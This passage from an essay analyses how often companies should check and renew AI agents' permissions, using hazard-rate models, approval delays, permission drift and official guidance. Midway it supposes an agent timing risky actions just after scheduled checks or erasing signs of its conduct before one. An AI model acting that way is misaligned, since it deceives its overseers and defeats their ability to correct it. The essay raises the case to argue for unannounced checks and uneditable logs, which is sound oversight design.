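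With a constant hazard, success declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *H* is the agent's half-life, which equals METR's 50 per cent time horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One possible reason is that long tasks consist of many parts, and failing at any of them ruins the whole.

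The error rate of 0.02 per hour in the earlier example corresponds to a half-life of about 35 hours of human work. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, the error rate is 0.1 per hour of clock time, and the best interval between checks falls from 3.2 hours to 1.4.

Checking an agent's work more often helps by keeping an error from ruining later work. It doesn't make the agent less likely to err if the risk per hour is constant, because eight one-hour stretches then carry the same total risk as one eight-hour stretch. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting each day's work right, and so a 25 per cent chance of finishing a two-day task. If someone reviews Monday's work and has the agent repeat it until it is right, the agent starts Tuesday with a 50 per cent chance of finishing.

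Ord's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, using one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five, should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. The later version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones. Agents therefore fail at fairly short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts.

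In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-hazard view after a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a more flexible curve, which can be written as

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*H*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant when *k* is 1 and declines over time when *k* is lower. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. The table shows what this would mean for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours.

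| Required chance of success | Longest task if *k* = 1 | Longest task if *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

The two curves therefore imply very different checking intervals for a company that wants the agent to be right 99 per cent of the time between checks. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the one with *k*, but its 99 per cent horizon is 20 times as long. Ord concludes that such horizons are deeply uncertain. A company should not derive a short interval from METR's chart, and would do better to count its own agent's errors.

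If the hazard really declined during a task, checks should come more often near the start. But the shape of the curve doesn't show that it did, because METR's tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent makes 0.2 errors per hour on half of a set of tasks and 0.01 on the other half, at constant rates. For ten-hour tasks, its average success rate is 52 per cent. A single constant hazard would predict 27 per cent for 20-hour tasks, but the average is 42 per cent, because the agent still succeeds at most of the easy ones. The hazard seems to decline although it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

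*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't rule out a hazard that rises during a task. Zhao uses the agreement between repeated runs of the same task to separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in the hazard during a task. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the chance that two runs both succeed would be the square of the chance that one does. The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the more often two runs of the same task have the same result.

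In METR's data, no analysis that Zhao counts as evidence pointed clearly to a declining hazard. In the older data set, comparisons of runs from separate batches pointed to a rising hazard for the five most capable models. The newer data set was less clear. The same comparison showed a rise for three of five models, but when Zhao compared all runs on only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten models showed one.

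The estimates also depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty. An apparent rise might only mean that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how hard it is for an agent. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

For now, equal intervals between checks are a reasonable default. In *BABA-Bench*, the study of agents that arranged patient care, 35 per cent of first breaches came in the first third of the run, close to what a constant rate would produce. An early check can still be worthwhile because, as Zhou and colleagues found, an early mistake spoils more of the later work.

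### What the models leave out

The square-root formula assumes that harm grows steadily until someone notices the error, but this isn't true of many errors. A duplicate invoice that the agent enters on Monday may do no harm until Friday's payment run, so one check on Friday morning is worth more than four spread evenly over the week.

Some errors do all their harm at once. If an agent sends money to a thief, finding out an hour later instead of a day later may not get it back. With an immediate loss *L*, the total cost per hour becomes *c*/*T* + *rL*. The interval no longer affects the harm, so the total is lowest if the manager never checks. The manager should therefore check such actions before the agent takes them, whatever the schedule. Zhou and colleagues, whose model counts only time, likewise suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, even if the agent is usually accurate.

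Checking every payment in advance would be expensive, but a similar calculation shows which ones to check. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the manager spots 90 per cent of frauds, and a check costs $10. Checking a $40,000 payment prevents an expected loss of $36, while checking a $400 payment prevents an expected loss of 36 cents. A check is therefore worth its cost only for payments above about $11,000. A thief who knows the threshold could stay below it, so the company would also need to limit the total that the agent can pay to a new account.

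Checking more often does not help to catch errors that look correct. The formula for imperfect review assumes that each check has a fresh chance of catching an error, so at *d* = 0.9 two checks should catch 99 per cent of errors. But if nine errors in ten are obvious and the tenth looks like a normal entry, the manager will catch 90 per cent at the first check and no more at later ones.

Zhou and colleagues saw errors of this kind in 5 of the 40 trials in their first study. In two hotel bookings, it wasn't clear whether the agent's choice counted as a mistake. In three Overcooked trials, people saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find where the problem had started, because the agent had carried on and they had expected it to correct itself. The model assumes that people always recognise a wrong result and find its source, so it underestimates the effect of such errors.

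The manager needs a different kind of check, such as comparing the ledger with the bank statement or calling the supplier about new bank details, because more frequent checks of the same kind won't help. Someone else could also do every third review, since they may notice what the manager overlooks.

The models also assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not a check is due. An agent that knows the timetable might put off a risky action until just after a check or tidy its records just before one. If all its errors come right after a check, even a perfect reviewer will find them only after a full interval, twice as long as the formula predicts.

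Unannounced checks help in some of these cases. Suppose an agent does something it shouldn't and removes all signs of it within an hour. Regular checks every four hours would never catch this if the agent started just after a check. Random checks that average one every four hours would have about a 22 per cent chance of falling within that hour, but they would take an average of four hours to reach an ordinary error, compared with two hours for regular checks. For the supplier accounts, the manager could keep the regular reviews and add an occasional unannounced one, using logs that the agent cannot edit.

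## What time limits cost in useful work

A review that takes the manager five minutes can hold up the agent for much longer. If the check-in is blocking and the manager is in a meeting, the agent does nothing until the meeting ends. Suppose the agent works for *T* hours between check-ins and waits *w* hours on average for an answer. It then works for this share of the time:

*T*/(*T* + *w*)

If an agent waits half an hour for reauthorization after every hour of work, it works 67 per cent of the time. With the same wait after every four hours of work, it works 89 per cent of the time. If a manager answers in five minutes, an agent with the hourly limit works 92 per cent of the time, so answering faster can save more working time than asking less often.

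The agent loses much more time when it needs approval at night. If it gets an approval at 4 p.m. and asks again at 8 p.m., nobody may see the request until 9 a.m., and the agent loses 13 hours. On a Friday, the request may wait until Monday morning, and the agent loses 61 hours. The table compares an agent that always gets an answer in half an hour with one whose manager answers that quickly only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. and deals with any overnight request at 9 a.m.

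| Time between check-ins | Share of time worked if someone always answers | Hours worked per day with one manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 67% | 7 |
| 2 hours | 80% | 8 |
| 4 hours | 89% | 12 |
| 8 hours | 94% | 16 |

The manager could avoid the overnight loss by giving a 15-hour approval at 6 p.m., but then nobody would check the agent until 9 a.m. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read and match invoices overnight and leave the payments until morning.

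Idle time doesn't always matter. An agent draws no salary, and a supplier due to be paid on Friday is unaffected if the agent schedules the payment at noon instead of ten. But if each hour of the agent's work is worth $40 to the company, a half-hour wait for a check adds $20 to the $10 cost of the manager's time. In the earlier example, that would lengthen the best interval between checks from 3.2 hours to 5.5.

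### Longer tasks and faster agents

Time limits delay long tasks more than short ones. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. An agent working five times as fast as a person would finish such a task in eight hours. If it started at 9 a.m. on Monday, it would finish at 5 p.m. without check-ins, or at 5:30 with one check-in after four hours. If one manager had to handle hourly check-ins, the agent would stop at 7 p.m. with an hour's work left, wait overnight for the manager, and finish at 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

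Some agents already run this long. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that multi-agent systems were operating autonomously for hours. Its figures on turn length cover only interactive sessions, so they are weak evidence of how long agents run when companies leave them unattended.

*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes software teams whose work has no natural end. A manager agent starts up when a new task arrives, hands parts of it to other agents, checks the results and refers only exceptions to a person. Osmani thinks some people may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents. If 500 agents all had to stop for half an hour to wait for one check-in, they would lose a total of 250 hours of working time.

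Agents can still do good work when people interrupt them less often. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per coding session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product also improved over those months, so fewer interventions may not have caused the higher success rate.

Faster agents also lose a larger share of their time waiting if the interval is a number of steps. At 20 steps a minute, an agent reaches a limit of 4,800 steps in four hours, then waits half an hour for the manager to answer. At 40 steps a minute, it reaches the limit in two hours but waits just as long, so the share of time it spends working falls from 89 to 80 per cent. Doubling the agent's speed therefore increases its output by only 80 per cent.

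### How short limits lead to permanent permission

People who are tired of renewing an agent's permission can broaden it or remove its end date. Osmani calls this "permission laundering" and blames approval fatigue. The company may then have less control than if it had set a longer limit at first.

Suppose the manager has a 1 per cent chance at each renewal of giving up and making the permission permanent. The chance of this happening within a year is about 92 per cent with renewals every working day and 11 per cent with monthly renewals. The 1 per cent is invented, and a monthly renewal may annoy people more if it takes longer, but each daily renewal would have to be far less irritating than a monthly one for the time limit to last as long.

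*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber-security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example of where such a shortcut can lead. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every request.

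Product settings can encourage the same drift. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the default permissions in Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command, which can do far more damage, is permanent for that project or command. Tencent partly makes up for this by requiring approval again when a command looks suspicious. For example, a developer who has approved a command that fetches documentation may have to approve it again if the agent adds an instruction to write a file.

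No one knows how often having to renew an agent's permission leads people to make it permanent. The best evidence is about prompts to approve single actions. Anthropic, for example, found that a quarter of interactive coding sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company can still guard against permanent permission with little effort by having an administrator set a maximum term that the agent's owner can't remove.

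### Alternatives to a fixed schedule

A company can reduce waiting in several ways without giving up review altogether.

| Alternative | What it saves | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals set by risk | Reviews of harmless work | Someone can rate the risk in advance | A dangerous request looks routine |
| Checks triggered by events | Stops when nothing has changed | A monitor can detect the changes that matter | A gradual or unlisted change triggers nothing |
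| Stops the agent asks for | Stops when the agent knows what to do | The agent recognises its own uncertainty | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Reviews that don't block | All the waiting | Mistakes can be put right later | The harm is permanent |
| Longer intervals for a good record | Reviews of a reliable agent | Future work resembles past work | The model or the task changes |
| Approval by another AI system | Most of the waiting and the person's time | The reviewer catches the agent's mistakes | Both systems make the same mistake |

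**Intervals set by risk.** Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, uses an agent for internal IT requests. According to IMDA, Dayos rated each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

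Out of 1,000 requests, engineers therefore approve 300 and handle 100 themselves. The weak point is how Dayos rates reversibility. It treats password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets an employee's password for an impostor, the impostor could copy the employee's files that afternoon. Changing the password back two weeks later wouldn't undo that.

**Checks triggered by events.** IMDA suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The finance department could pause its agent when a supplier's invoice is double the usual amount. As with any threshold, a thief could avoid the check by keeping the invoice just below that amount.

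False alarms can also make the agent wait again. An agent that takes 1,200 steps an hour would stop 12 times an hour if the monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of steps. To cause no more than one false stop in an eight-hour day, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one step in 9,600. Monitoring a few important events, such as changes of bank details, is more practical than monitoring every step.

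**Stops the agent asks for** take little time away from useful work because the agent waits only when it has a question. Anthropic found that its coding agent asked more often on harder tasks. But an agent that has been fooled by a fraudulent email has no reason to ask. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. On that view, an agent's questions can add to the required stops but can't replace them.

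An agent can keep doing reversible work while it waits for a review, and queue anything irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 1,200 steps an hour would queue about five actions during a half-hour wait.

Over a 13-hour night, the agent would queue about 125 irreversible actions for approval, and the manager would be tempted to approve them all at once in the morning. The agent may also get stuck long before then. The first irreversible action comes after about six minutes on average, and if the rest of the job depends on it, the agent has to wait for approval. Queuing works best for jobs made up of many separate pieces, such as invoices from different suppliers.

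**Agents with a good record could get longer intervals between reauthorizations.** The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents little independence at first and expanding it in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce it. Osmani recommends raising autonomy only as evidence accumulates, and ties it to how well people can verify the work. An agent may deserve more autonomy when changing payment software that has strong tests and an easy way to undo the change than when changing documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

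A short error-free record is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that has worked for 20 days without an error could still plausibly make errors on as many as one day in seven (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range). To show with the same confidence that it gets fewer than one payment in 1,000 wrong, the company would need about 3,000 correct payments in a row, checked by a reviewer who would have noticed a wrong one. Replacing the model should shorten the interval again, because the record covers only the old model's work.

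**Approval by another AI system.** Osmani's example is Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex that uses a separate reviewer agent to handle requests a person would otherwise have to approve. If the reviewer answers in ten seconds, an agent with hourly checks works 99.7 per cent of the time, and the 8 p.m. request no longer has to wait until morning.

An AI reviewer may also be more careful than a tired person. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the automatic check did far better than the human testers. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so the test doesn't show how well a model would judge an ordinary-looking invoice from a fraudster.

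Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. A misleading email that fools one copy of a model would probably fool another.

IMDA's framework describes a related problem at Cyber Sierra, a security-compliance company. It built an agent to answer compliance questionnaires, with a second model to check whether each answer matched the evidence. The agent gave wrong answers when its files included expired documents. A checker that only compares answers with the evidence would accept an answer that accurately quotes an expired certificate. The company solved the problem by recording expiry dates and using fixed rules to select current documents, instead of relying on either model to detect expired ones.

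The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. This division is sensible for single actions, but an AI reviewer is a poor substitute for a person when renewing an agent's authority. Even if it catches every dangerous request, it can't decide for the manager whether the company still wants the work, so a renewal without a person's decision is effectively automatic.

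### A fixed limit as a backstop

Each of these alternatives depends on a monitor detecting a change, the agent asking, or a reviewer opening the audit. A fixed limit works even if none of these things happens and everyone has forgotten the agent. It also protects against mistakes in the alternatives, such as a monitor that someone disconnected during an upgrade.

A long time limit takes away very little working time. An agent that works for 30 days and then waits a day for renewal works 97 per cent of the time. The company can avoid that delay by requesting renewal early. If the permission ends on the 30th and the request goes out on the 23rd, the agent keeps working during that week and stops only if nobody has renewed the permission by the deadline. The deadline should fall during office hours.

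But a time limit long enough to be tolerable may expire too late to prevent harm. If an agent goes wrong at a random moment in a 30-day term, it has 15 days left on average, and a thief needs only minutes. Cutting the term to one day would reduce the average to 12 hours, which is still too long to stop a theft, and would bring back the daily renewals that tempt people to make permission permanent.

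This is a good objection to relying on the backstop alone, but it is less persuasive if the company also limits what the agent can do each day. Suppose the agent can pay at most £2,000 a day to new accounts. Over 30 days, the company could lose at most £60,000 this way. If it can afford to lose only £20,000, it could renew the permission every ten days, or keep the 30-day term and lower the daily limit to about £670. The lower limit would cause no extra check-ins unless genuine payments exceeded it.

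That kind of calculation doesn't work for confidential information, because one email can reveal the whole payroll. The company has to block that email or require approval before the agent sends it. A monthly limit helps prevent a different problem, where an agent still has access to payroll a year after anyone needed it to.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar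 procedure.

Article 14 sets no interval for check-ins. Its most specific rule on approval concerns remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

It also doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. According to the law firm Cooley, these dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

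An agent that only pays invoices would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, but a general-purpose agent might not. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, draft guidelines would treat a system as high-risk if its documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Adding a human check would not by itself exempt it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. Monthly renewal wouldn't solve this, because the reviewer would have no record of the drift.

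Singapore's framework comes closer to recommending time limits. IMDA says an agent's authorisation should generally be "time- or session-bound", but its advice on authorisation and human oversight doesn't specify a number of hours or days. It recommends human approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and acknowledges that continuously overseeing every agent becomes impractical at scale. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since few refusals and very fast responses may mean they are approving requests without reading them.

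IMDA advises denying an action by default if human supervisors can't be reached. If a company follows this advice and its supervisors can't be reached overnight, any action that needs approval has to wait until morning.

The guidance from the United States and its allies, announced on 1 May by the US cyber-security agency CISA (2026), doesn't set an interval either. It recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, explicit expiry timers on delegated authority, and controls that interrupt long-running tasks. It also recommends that people approve high-impact actions in advance and that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of the supplier-accounts work. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended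 that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

The agencies accept that some useful work will be lost under these measures. Until standards mature, they advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that it is too early to require particular forms of oversight, and that approving every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. This argument is strongest against requiring approval at every step. A monthly renewal causes much less friction, and a rule requiring one could still let companies choose how they supervise the agent between renewals.
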